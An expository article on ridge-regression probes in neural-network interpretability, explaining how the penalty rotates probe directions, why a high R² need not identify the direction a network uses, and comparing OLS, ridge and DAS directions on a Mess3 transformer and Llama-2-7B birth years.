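# Ridge probes for physical quantities in neural networks

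## What a ridge probe is and what its score measures

A ridge probe is a penalised linear regression that predicts a known quantity from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these probes to find out whether a network that generates video or forecasts trajectories contains information about speed, position, gravity or energy. The regression produces a set of weights, which define a direction in the space of the network's internal states. Its score, R², measures how well it predicts the quantity on new data. Researchers disagree about what a high score shows about the network, although the arithmetic is old and undisputed.

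### Activations, observables and linear codes

A neural network processes an input through a stack of layers. Its activation at a layer is the vector of numbers it computes there for one input. A physical observable is a measurable quantity of the system the network models, with a known value for each input.

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) rendered 200 clips of a ball rolling across a floor, each at a constant speed between 0.03 and 0.12 metres per second. They added noise to the clips and passed them through three video generators. These generators are diffusion transformers, which produce video by removing noise in steps. The generators divide a compressed clip into small patches, or tokens, and each token has one activation vector at every layer. The probe is a regression from these activations to the ball's true speed, which is known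 from the simulator.

Speed is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it from the activations on clips outside the probe's training set. A linear code is a stronger claim, that equal steps in speed give equal steps along some direction, or within some small subspace, of the activations. Speed can be linearly decodable without a linear code. Suppose a network had only five on-off features, one for each of five equal bands of speed. A linear probe with a negligible penalty would predict the middle of the correct band every time and reach an R² of 0.96, though nothing in the network would vary smoothly with speed.

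A single probe's weights give one direction in the activations that predicts speed, out of possibly many. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) trained a linear probe for speed, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until R² fell below 0.1. For physical variables, it could fit tens of mutually perpendicular probes before performance neared chance.

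### The regression and its penalty

Take n inputs. Input j has an activation aⱼ with d coordinates, and the observable has the value fⱼ. The ridge probe consists of the weight vector w and the offset b that minimise

Σⱼ (w·aⱼ + b − fⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum is the squared prediction error, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and the result is an OLS probe. The penalty leaves b alone, and the best b simply makes the average prediction equal the average observable. One can therefore subtract the means from the activations and the observable beforehand and drop b. Stack the centred activations as the rows of an n × d matrix A, and the centred observables in a vector f. Setting the gradient to zero then gives

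w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀf

where I is the identity matrix. If there are more coordinates than inputs, as with the 200 clips of the ball, AᵀA has no inverse, and infinitely many OLS solutions fit the training data equally well. Any positive λ leaves exactly one solution.

The closed form hides what the penalty does to the direction of w. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, bring it out by rewriting the problem in principal components. These are perpendicular axes in activation space, chosen so that the activations' coordinates along different axes are uncorrelated. The cross terms between weights vanish, and the objective splits into d separate problems with one weight each. For a component v, write zⱼ = v·aⱼ for the coordinate of input j along it. The best weight is Σⱼzⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼzⱼ² + λ), or, after dividing top and bottom by n,

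w_v = cov(z, f) / (σ_v² + λ/n)

Here cov(z, f) is the covariance between the coordinate and the observable over the n inputs, and σ_v² is the variance of the activations along v.

An invented example shows how strongly the denominator can affect the probe's direction. Suppose the observable has variance 1. Along one component, the activations have variance 4 and covariance 0.8 with the observable; along another, they have variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.0005. The first component explains 16% of the observable's variance and the second explains 0.25%, but OLS gives them weights of 0.2 and 5, so the probe's direction is about 2 degrees from the second component. Setting λ/n to 0.1 changes the weights to 0.195 and 0.005, which rotates the direction by about 86 degrees, until it lies almost along the first component. R² on the training data falls only from 0.1625 to 0.1599, so two probes with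 nearly the same score can point in nearly perpendicular directions.

When λ is small, sampling noise alone can produce large weights on low-variance components. A component with no true relation to the observable still has a sample covariance with it of about σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_f is the observable's standard deviation. OLS divides this by σ_v², giving a weight of about σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks. The ridge penalty adds λ/n to the denominator, so the weight goes to zero instead.

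When λ is very large, σ_v² is negligible beside λ/n, and the weights become proportional to the covariances. The probe then points along the covariance direction, which is the vector of covariances between each activation coordinate and the observable, scaled to length one. Emneby and colleagues point out that this is not the direction of greatest variance, because a component that varies a lot but has no covariance with the observable gets no weight. As λ grows, the weights also shrink towards zero, so every prediction approaches the mean and R² falls to 0, even though the probe's direction converges.

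The effect of the penalty λ depends on the sample size n, because ridge regression adds λ/n to the variance of each component. *PhyLatent* (2026), which studies networks that predict how a scene will change, probed robot and object states with λ = 1 and up to 12,000 samples. With 12,000 samples, this penalty adds roughly 0.0001 to each variance, which has little effect except on the components with the lowest variance.

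### Fitting and scoring the probe

The analyst first decides which numbers count as the activation, which for the ball means choosing a layer and a way to pool its tokens. Kneifl and colleagues average either over all tokens or over a small disk around the ball that covers 1–2% of them. Because the speed is constant within a clip, they also average over time, which leaves one vector per clip. For quantities that change during a clip, each time slice is a separate sample. An analyst who tries several layers and reports the best one must choose it without the test data. Barenholtz (2026) does this in *World Properties without World Models* by validating within the training set.

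The next step is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty does not depend on the coordinate's scale. Both statistics must come from the training data alone.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) choose the ridge penalty λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training set. For each candidate λ, they predict each item from a fit to all the others, then keep the λ with the smallest total error. This λ gives the best predictions but may not give the most useful direction.

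The data should be split by video or trajectory, never by frame. Frames from one clip share the same ball, floor and speed. If a clip's frames appear in both the training and test sets, a probe that only identifies the clip will still appear to predict its speed. Kneifl and colleagues therefore assign whole videos to five folds, fit on four and score on the fifth, repeating this for each fold. *PhyLatent* keeps each episode entirely on one side of a 70/30 split. Gurnee and Tegmark, who probe language models for release dates among other things, keep all works by one creator on the same side of the split.

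The score on the held-out data is

R² = 1 − Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̂ⱼ)² / Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)²

where f̂ⱼ is the prediction and f̄ the mean of the observable. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. For the video generator Wan 2.1, the probe on tokens around the ball reaches 0.98 for speed. The speeds have a standard deviation of about 0.026 metres per second, so 0.98 corresponds to a typical error of just under 0.004.

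R² has no lower limit on new data. If every prediction is too high by exactly two standard deviations of the observable, R² is −3, even though the predictions correlate perfectly with the observable. One of the probes that Kneifl and colleagues applied unchanged to a different background scored −2,483. A negative R² can result from a wrong offset or scale as easily as from missing information, and reporting the correlation as well helps distinguish these cases.

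Refitting the probe after shuffling the observable's values across videos gives a baseline score for when the activations and the observable are unrelated. For the video generators, this baseline averaged −0.056. The score also depends on how much labelled data the probe is trained on. In *PhyLatent*, a probe of the comparison model LeWM scored 0.268 with 1% of the training data and 0.744 with all of it, although the network was the same. R² therefore describes the activation, the probe and the amount of labelled data together.

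### From weights to an intervention

The probe's weights apply to standardised coordinates, so they must be converted to give a direction in the network's own activation space. Dividing each weight by σᵢ, the standard deviation of coordinate i, gives the weight in the original coordinates. Scaling the resulting vector to length one gives the probe direction v.

Skipping the division gives the wrong direction, but dividing can point the probe along an axis on which the activations barely vary, because a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 has its weight multiplied by 100. This undoes part of the penalty's effect. Even at very large λ, the mapped-back weight on coordinate i is proportional to its covariance with the observable divided by σᵢ², so the probe no longer tends to the covariance direction of the original activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) recommends comparing the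 activations' projection energy along the probe direction with that along random directions. The ratio was in the tens in most of Jiang's cases, but it averaged 1.0 for one pretrained network on a parity task, so deleting that direction would not have shown whether the network relied on it.

With v in hand, one can test it by an interchange. Take a base input, say a clip of a slow ball, and a source input, a clip of a fast one. Replace the base activation's component along v with the value that the component takes for the source:

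a′ = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

The rest of the network then runs from a′, which differs from the original activation only along v. If the network uses v for speed, the ball in its output should roll at about the speed of the source. If the output hardly changes, v predicts speed but contributes little to the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) turns this test into a training objective, and learns a direction by optimising the effect of interchanges instead of the prediction.

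The experimenter must edit the same activation that the probe was fitted to. Jiang notes that for one common family of language models, the standard software returns the last layer's activation only after a final normalisation. A direction fitted to that output doesn't match the unnormalised activation that an edit to the last block changes, and the software gives no error about the mismatch.

### Where the method came from

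Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of image networks. They compared these probes to thermometers because they take a reading without influencing the model. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself, so the probes were measuring how accessible that information was to a linear classifier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn the task. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probes to predict it. On real part-of-speech labels, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy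 and a small neural network 97.3%; on the random labels, they reached 71.2% and 92.8%. The neural probe's ability to memorise random labels became a standard argument for keeping probes linear, although the linear probe also memorised many of them.

Gurnee and Tegmark applied ridge probes to continuous quantities in large language models. They predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the Llama-2 models' activations on their names, with R² of 0.911 and 0.835 for the largest model. They warned that decoding a quantity does not show that the model uses it, and that a probe could construct latitude from features for membership in each country. Barenholtz calculates that a place's country alone predicts its latitude with an R² of 0.96. Static word vectors, which assign each word one vector regardless of context, reach 0.42 to 0.59 on the same datasets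 with the same kind of probe. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entities reach about 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, against roughly 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same items. Llama-2 keeps a real advantage on places, and Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. But the scores in these early papers no longer represent the current evidence.

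### Four claims that a high R² does not separate

Researchers have read a high score as support for at least four claims, and each calls for a test of its own.

1. The observable is linearly decodable: score the probe on whole held-out videos or trajectories and compare with shuffled labels.
2. Training put the observable there: fit the same probe to the same architecture with random weights, the untrained baseline.
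3. The network computed it from a less readable input: fit the same probe to what the network receives, the input baseline.
4. The network uses it: perform an interchange along the direction and check that the output changes as a change in the observable should.

The claim about training and the claim about computation can each be false while the other is true. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so the digit became more readable than it was in the input without any training. A trained network, on the other hand, may preserve a speed that was already readable in its input and that random layers would have scrambled. Its probe score then beats the untrained baseline even though the network didn't compute speed. Interpreting a score also requires knowing the training objective. *PhyLatent* trains its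 network on physical targets related to the ones it later probes, so the paper treats the probe as a measure of decodability, not as independent validation.

The score gives the least evidence about whether the network uses the quantity. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports a dynamics model whose energy a linear probe predicts at R² ≈ 1, yet interchanging activations between inputs along the probe's direction affects the next-step prediction no more than doing so along a matched random direction. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models of fluid flow, reports a direction that predicted the flow's spectral shape almost perfectly, but pushing the model's internal state along it changed nothing.

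A null result of this kind is evidence that the network does not use the probe's direction, but the network may still use the observable. Jiang deleted the probe's direction from several networks and refitted the probe on what was left. In practically every case the new probe was about as accurate as the old one, for instance 0.988 after the deletion against 0.987 before. The information was still present along other directions, which the network may have been using. Positive results can also mislead, because an edit can push activations to values that never occur naturally and cause behaviour that the network does not normally show. An interchange reduces this risk by copying a value from a real input, but the combination of that value with the rest of the base activation may still be one that never occurs naturally.

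Probes can decode the rolling ball's heading (left or right) and its speed, but the evidence that the network uses this information is more limited. Kneifl and colleagues could change the generated motion with the heading probe. They found no workable way to steer the ball's speed, even though the probe predicts speed with a score of 0.98.

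## Three small examples in which the best predictor is not the direction used

A probe can predict an observable perfectly from a direction that has no effect on the network's output, even when there are only two activation coordinates. With two coordinates, we can calculate by hand how well the probe predicts and what an interchange along its direction does.

Write q for the observable and e for noise that is independent of it. Let m = λ/n, the amount that the ridge penalty adds to each variance. All the named quantities have mean 0 and variance 1. The examples use true variances and covariances, as if the probe had unlimited data, so sampling noise plays no part in them and a larger dataset would change nothing. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is the vector of their covariances with q, the ridge solution becomes

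w = (Σ + mI)⁻¹ c

We describe each probe with two numbers. The first is the squared correlation between its readout w·a and q. This is the R² the probe would have if we rescaled its predictions to undo the shrinkage, so it stays meaningful even at infinite m, where R² itself is 0. For the second, we draw many pairs of base and source inputs independently, perform the interchange along the probe direction, and take the slope from regressing the change in the output on the difference in q between source and base. A slope of 1 means that the output changes by as much as q does, on average.

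| Example | Activations | Output | Probe direction | Squared correlation at m = 0, 1, ∞ | Slope at m = 0, 1, ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cancelling noise | (q + e, e) | first coordinate | (1 + m, −1) | 1, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1 |
| B. Unused clean copy | (q + e, q) | first coordinate | (m, 1 + m) | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 1 |
| C. Correlated quantity | (q, r), correlation 0.8 | second coordinate | (0.36 + m, 0.8m) | 1, 0.95, 0.92 | 0, 0.64, 0.8 |

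In examples A and B the output is q + e, so raising q by 1 without changing the noise should raise the output by 1. In example C the output is r, so changing q alone should have no effect on the output.

### Cancelling noise

Suppose the first coordinate is q + e, the sum of a ball's speed and the clip's brightness, and the second is e alone. The coordinates have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, and only the first covaries with q. Solving the ridge equations with penalty m gives a direction proportional to (1 + m, −1), so the readout is proportional to (1 + m)q + me. With no penalty, the brightness cancels and the prediction is perfect. The second coordinate contains no information about speed, but its weight is then equal in size and opposite in sign to the first's because the probe uses it to subtract the brightness.

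The subtraction improves prediction but weakens the interchange. For example, a base with q = 0 and e = 0 has activation (0, 0), and a source with q = 2 and e = 1 has activation (3, 1). The OLS direction is (1, −1) scaled to length one, and an interchange along it changes the base activation to (1, −1). The probe then predicts 2, the source's speed. But half of that change came from lowering the brightness coordinate, which does not affect the output. The output therefore rises by 1 instead of 2, which gives the slope of 0.5.

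As m grows, the probe does less cancelling and turns towards the first coordinate. At infinite m the interchange copies the whole of that coordinate, and the slope is 1. But this copies the source's brightness along with its speed, which the slope does not measure. The mean squared difference between the edited output and the output that the base would have had with the source's speed and the base's own brightness does measure it. This error is 0.5 for the OLS direction, 0.4 at m = 1 and 2 at infinite m, the same as leaving the network alone. The error is lowest, about 0.30, at a penalty near m = 0.5 rather than at infinite m, where the edit is right on average.

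### An unused clean copy

Now let the second coordinate hold a clean copy of q, while the output still depends only on the noisy first coordinate. The OLS probe puts all its weight on the copy because the copy already predicts q perfectly. An interchange along that direction changes only the copy, so the output does not change. An experimenter would see a perfect score and a slope of 0, and might conclude that the network does not use q, even though its output follows q one for one.

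A penalty favors spreading the weight over both coordinates, and the direction tends to (1, 1). The slope then reaches 1, but partly because the clean copy helps to move the noisy coordinate, which it never does in the network's normal operation. The interchange adds up the source's differences on both coordinates and changes each coordinate by half the total. The output therefore changes by the difference in q plus half the difference in noise. Copying only the first coordinate, the one the output depends on, would have carried over the full difference in noise.

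These numbers are for unstandardised coordinates. If the analyst standardises the coordinates first and maps the weights back, the direction in example B tends to (1, 2) as the penalty grows, and the slope never exceeds 0.6.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes a hand-built network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and its output copies the second. A probe on the first unit reads i + j perfectly and a probe on the third reads k perfectly, yet neither unit affects the output. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Replacing the first unit's value with 9, its value for the input (4, 5, 6), leaves the output at 6. If the network computed its output by adding the first and third units, the replacement would change the output to 12.

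If i + j is the observable and k is the noise, the middle and third units form example A, and the middle and first units form example B, except for the scale of the noise. Because the middle unit is the sum of the other two, a probe on the whole layer can predict i + j perfectly with the weights (1 + t, −t, t) for any number t. Interchanges along these directions give slopes between −0.18 and 0.68, depending on t. A vanishingly small ridge penalty selects the shortest of these weight vectors, which gives a slope of 0.5, but this selection uses no information about the output. The network does depend on i + j, through its middle unit.

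### A correlated quantity

In examples A and B, a heavy penalty seems to fix the problem. Example C shows what a heavy penalty can do when the network does not use the observable at all. Suppose heavy balls in a dataset tend to be large, with a correlation of 0.8 between mass q and radius r. The activations encode both, but the output depends only on the radius.

The OLS probe for mass puts no weight on the radius, since mass has a coordinate of its own. An interchange along the probe's direction leaves the output unchanged, which is correct because the network doesn't use mass. Any penalty moves some of the weight to the radius, because the radius covaries with mass and splitting the weight between the two coordinates lowers its squared norm. At infinite m, the direction is (1, 0.8) and the slope is 0.8. The interchange then changes the radius whenever the source and base differ in mass,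 so the network appears to use mass.

Examples B and C can produce almost identical measurements. At m = 0, prediction is perfect and the slope is 0 in both, which is misleading in B and correct in C. At m = 1, the slopes are 0.60 and 0.64 and the squared correlations are 0.90 and 0.95, although the output follows q in B and depends on a different quantity in C. No single value of m gives the right answer in both. A weak penalty risks missing an observable that the network uses, and a strong one risks the false conclusion that the network uses an observable that only correlates with what it uses.

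More data of the same kind can't resolve this, but an experimenter with a simulator can resolve it by making balls whose mass and radius vary independently. The covariance of radius with mass then falls to 0, so at every penalty the probe points along the mass coordinate and the slope is 0.

### Why the fit does not find the direction used

All three patterns follow from one short calculation. Let the output be linear in the activations, y = u·a, and let v be the probe direction. An interchange changes the output by (u·v)(v·Δa), where Δa is the difference between the source and base activations. Because the source is independent of the base, the covariance of Δa with the difference in q is 2c, and the variance of that difference is 2 var(q). The factors of 2 cancel, leaving

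slope = (u·v)(v·c) / var(q)

The first factor, u·v, describes how much the output depends on the direction, and the second, v·c, describes how the activations covary with the observable. The ridge solution contains Σ, c and m but not u, so a fit for prediction chooses the same direction regardless of how the rest of the network uses it. If the output in example B had depended on the clean copy instead, the same OLS probe, with the same perfect score, would have had a slope of 1.

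This lack of information about u matters because optimizing for prediction favors directions that cancel whatever obscures the observable and that use the cleanest source available, and the network may do neither. A more accurate fit would not correct this bias, since the OLS probes in the table already fit perfectly.

For the covariance direction, the result is simpler still. Substituting v = c/‖c‖ gives

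slope = u·c / var(q) = cov(y, q) / var(q)

This is the slope of an ordinary regression of the output on the observable, which is 1 in examples A and B and 0.8 in example C. One could calculate it from the network's inputs and outputs alone, without editing any activations. So for a linear output, a strong correlation between the output and the observable guarantees a large average effect along the covariance direction, whatever produces the correlation. The scatter around the slope still carries information that the correlation lacks. If the output is not linear in the activations, the identity holds only approximately, if at all.

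Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a useful distinction for interpretability research between the association that a probe measures and the effect of an intervention. In a pilot study of 50 papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half of 186 claims as stronger than the evidence for them. Example C complicates the distinction because the experimenter does intervene, and correctly finds that moving the activation along (1, 0.8) moves the output, but then mistakenly treats that direction as representing only mass.

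### Weights that extract a signal and the pattern that expresses it

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they decoded mental states from brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish two vectors that one decoder defines. The extraction filter is the vector of weights w, by which one multiplies the recording x to get an estimate ŝ = w·x of the signal. The activation pattern p describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel of the recording. It is the vector for which

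x = pŝ + remainder

with a remainder that is uncorrelated with ŝ. The two jobs call for different vectors because a filter must suppress other activity as well as pick up the signal. Someone who builds a device for a paralysed patient to communicate through wants the best filter. A surgeon who needs to know where a brain function resides wants the pattern, and could cut in the wrong place by reading the filter as a map.

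Their simplest illustration is example A with a heartbeat as the noise. They also construct a case in which the filter is more misleading. Two conditions differ only in the average of channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Including channel 2 raises the correlation with the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

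The pattern p can be computed easily from the filter w, because it is proportional to Σw, the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output. In the constructed case this gives (1, 0), which correctly leaves out channel 2. For an OLS probe, w = Σ⁻¹c, so Σw = c and the pattern is the covariance direction. As m increases from 0 to infinity, the ridge penalty therefore rotates the probe from the OLS extraction filter to the OLS probe's activation pattern.

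The conversion is not appropriate for a heavily penalised probe, though. At infinite m in example A, w already points along the covariance direction (1, 0). Multiplying it by Σ gives (2, 1), which is 27 degrees away, because the probe's readout contains noise and the pattern also shows where that noise appears. Haufe and colleagues warn that poor signal extraction affects the pattern in this way, and note that the pattern exactly equals the covariance for OLS but not for penalised fits.

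A penalty chosen for prediction can bring a classifier's weights closer to the true pattern but still leave them well short of it. One paper simulated 64 channels with a weak signal and a strong distractor, then compared the vectors from several classifiers with the true pattern. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the pattern. A penalty on the squared weights, set by cross-validation, raised this to 0.76, while the recovered patterns and the plain covariances reached 0.96 or more. The paper rejects the idea that penalising a decoder makes its weights interpretable.

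Filters and patterns also differ greatly in trained language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* examined 150 classifiers that separate two kinds of internal state in two models.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that the median cosine between these classifiers' weights and patterns was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The weights also depended more on the training data than the patterns did. Among five refits of each classifier on different subsets, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns.

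A pattern describes how activations vary with the observable, not what the output depends on. In example C, the pattern is (1, 0.8), which includes the radius. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that when two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one also highlights the channels of the other. Researchers cannot determine from the recordings whether the correlation comes from the brain or from how the experimenter chose the stimuli. Emneby and colleagues point out that the weights of a probe on a neural network can be tested by intervention, unlike weights in neuroimaging.

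### Prediction and steering in language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran such a test for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. Their labels have two values, such as true and false, so the covariance direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and the directions they tested are those a ridge probe gives over the whole range of penalties. They measured how well each direction separated the classes on new texts. They then added each direction to the model's activations and measured the change in behaviour, scaling the directions so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

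In every model and for both concepts, the best direction for prediction was not the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of the averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. We would expect this from the small examples, because adding a unit vector along v changes a linear output by u·v, which rises with the penalty from 0.71 to 1 in example A, from 0 to 0.71 in B and from 0 to 0.62 in C. But since u·v rises even in C, stronger steering near the covariance direction does not by itself show that the model uses the concept the experimenter labelled.

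The heaviest penalty was also not always the best for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had an effect 27–56% stronger than the difference of the averages, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for the two measurements. The effect of a given penalty also depends on the scale of the model's activations. The average variance of an activation coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model, so a penalty of m = 10 would be overwhelming in the first and negligible in the second.

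## Belief states and birth years: how the penalty changes the direction

Emneby and colleagues fitted the same probes at many penalties and measured how an intervention along each direction changed the network's output. One target was a set of probabilities for the hidden state of a random process, and the other was a person's year of birth. Neither is a physical observable, but the study is still relevant to physical probes because in both cases one can say exactly what the network should output after the intervention, which is much harder for a video of a rolling ball.

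### A process with three hidden states

The first testbed is a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process called Mess3. The process has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols, A, B or C, at each step. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes two parameters, x, which controls the moves between states, and α, which sets how likely each state is to emit its own symbol. Emneby and colleagues use x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. In the usual form of Mess3, these values mean that the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each other symbol with probability 0.075.

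An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each state. These three probabilities are the belief state, and they are all that an ideal predictor needs to remember about the past. Before the first symbol, each state has probability 1/3. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and the next symbol will be another A with probability 0.67. If the next symbol is B instead, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

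In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 64 activation coordinates to predict the next symbol. An unpenalised linear regression recovered the belief almost perfectly from the transformer's activations, and the fit became much worse when they shuffled the beliefs across sequences. They did not test whether changing the activations along the regression's directions would change the predictions.

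Emneby and colleagues ran that test on the same trained network. They passed all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols through it and weighted each by its probability, so this dataset has no sampling noise. The probe predicts all three probabilities. Because these sum to one, its weights span a plane in activation space instead of a line. The angles reported below for Mess3 are the larger of the two angles between planes. To steer the network towards a new belief, they make the smallest change to the activation that makes the probe read out that belief. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the network's next-symbol probabilities after this change and the probabilities that the new belief implies, averaged over 496 target beliefs.

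### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The second testbed builds on *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024). They used partial least squares, a regression that predicts from a few directions. The first of these is the covariance direction. When they pushed Llama-2-13B's activations along the first direction for birth year, the model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper moved from the correct 1902 to as late as 1941 and as early as 1619. Since some directions do change the stated birth year, a probe direction that has no effect must be the wrong one.

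Emneby and colleagues ran the smaller Llama-2-7B on 8,000 prompts, each a name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit is the decade. They probed the 4,096 activation coordinates in layer 8 at the last token of the name. They tracked the model's expected decade, which is the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them.

The intervention is an interchange, which copies the source's component along a direction into the base. If the base is a person born in the 1920s and the source is a person born in the 1980s, an interchange along the right direction should move the expected decade from about 2 to about 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the interchange and the source's true decade.

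### Learning a direction from interchanges

Emneby and colleagues compare their probes with the direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network tests whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and its output is the sum of the two hidden units minus 1.8, where a positive result means that both inputs are 1.

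For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Suppose we want to edit the hidden units for (0, 1) as if the first input were 1, which should change the answer to yes. Copying the first hidden unit from the (1, 1) case gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still a no, because each unit mixes both inputs. If we instead rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, copy the first rotated coordinate and undo the rotation, the units become 0.60 and 1.28 and the output is 0.08, a yes.

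DAS learns the rotation by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. It performs many interchanges in the rotated coordinates, compares the network's outputs with the correct ones, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. Emneby and colleagues train a single direction this way for Llama and a pair of rotated coordinates for Mess3. Neither is trained to predict the target from the activations.

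### OLS, ridge and DAS compared

Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen ridge probes on each testbed and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. Probe loss is the mean squared error in predicting the target. For DAS, it is the error of a linear readout from the learned subspace.

| Testbed | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
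| Mess3 | OLS | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.0210 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On both testbeds the OLS probe predicts best, but intervening with it has almost no effect on the output. Its intervention loss on Llama is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halve that loss, and on Mess3 they reduce the intervention loss by a factor of more than 100.

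The birth-year target has variance 1, so R² on the fitted data is one minus the probe loss. This R² is 0.93 for OLS, 0.75 for ridge and 0.31 for DAS. Ranking the three directions by R² reverses their order by intervention.

As λ grows on Llama, the probe direction turns steadily from the OLS direction towards the DAS direction. It is closest to DAS at the λ with the lowest intervention loss, then turns away again. On Mess3, the intervention loss also rises past the best λ, but the angle to DAS does not. Variance alone does not determine the ridge direction. The largest principal component of Llama's activations has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the chosen ridge direction, yet the probe direction has only a small component along it.

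### Why OLS puts its weight where activations barely vary

As the first section showed, OLS divides each component's covariance with the target by the component's variance, so sampling noise alone can put a large weight on a component that barely varies. With 8,000 prompts and a target of variance 1, a component with standard deviation σ that is unrelated to birth year typically gets an OLS weight of about 0.011/σ.

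If σ is 0.01, that weight is 1.1. A component that really tracks birth year, with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target, has a covariance of 0.6 and an OLS weight of 0.15, so the noise gets seven times the weight of the signal. At λ = 10,000, the penalty adds 1.25 to each variance, which reduces the signal's weight to 0.11 and the noise's weight to about 0.0001.

The noise component dominates the OLS direction but barely affects the prediction, because a weight of 1.1 on something that varies by 0.01 changes the readout by only about 0.011. Its effect in an interchange is small for the same reason. For a linear output, the slope formula of the previous section implies that the average effect of an interchange is at most the output's sensitivity to the activations times σ_v/σ_f, where σ_v is the standard deviation along the probe direction and σ_f that of the target.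 On Llama, σ_v is 0.14 for OLS and 1.96 for ridge, so a typical OLS interchange moves the activation about 1/14 as far as a ridge interchange. On Mess3 it moves the activation about 1/21,000 as far. These null results therefore show that the natural variation along the OLS directions is too small to matter, but they don't rule out an effect from a much larger push.

Emneby and colleagues checked whether Llama's covariances look like noise. They used half the prompts to find the principal components and the other half to measure the covariances, and 3,976 of the 4,096 components came out within three standard errors of zero. Noise alone would leave about 11 components outside that range, and they found 120. But the test cannot show that the other 3,976 are pure noise. If each had a true correlation of 0.01 with birth year, few would be detectable individually, but together they would explain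 about 40% of the variance in birth year.

Components that have no effect individually could still have one together. To test this, Emneby and colleagues restricted DAS to the 100 components with the largest OLS weights on Llama and found no direction with a noticeable effect. These components hold 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, so most of the probe remains untested. On Mess3, they ran the same search over seven components, which hold more than 99.9% of the squared weight, and again found no such direction.

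### Choosing the penalty by prediction or by intervention

Testing on held-out data is the usual safeguard against fitting noise. Ridge has the lower held-out loss on Llama, and OLS has the lower one on Mess3. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the Llama probes on 80% of the prompts, the OLS loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge loss only rose from 0.27 to 0.28. On a similar split of the Mess3 sequences, the held-out loss was 0.00043 for OLS and 0.0049 for ridge, even though the OLS probe has almost no effect on the output there.

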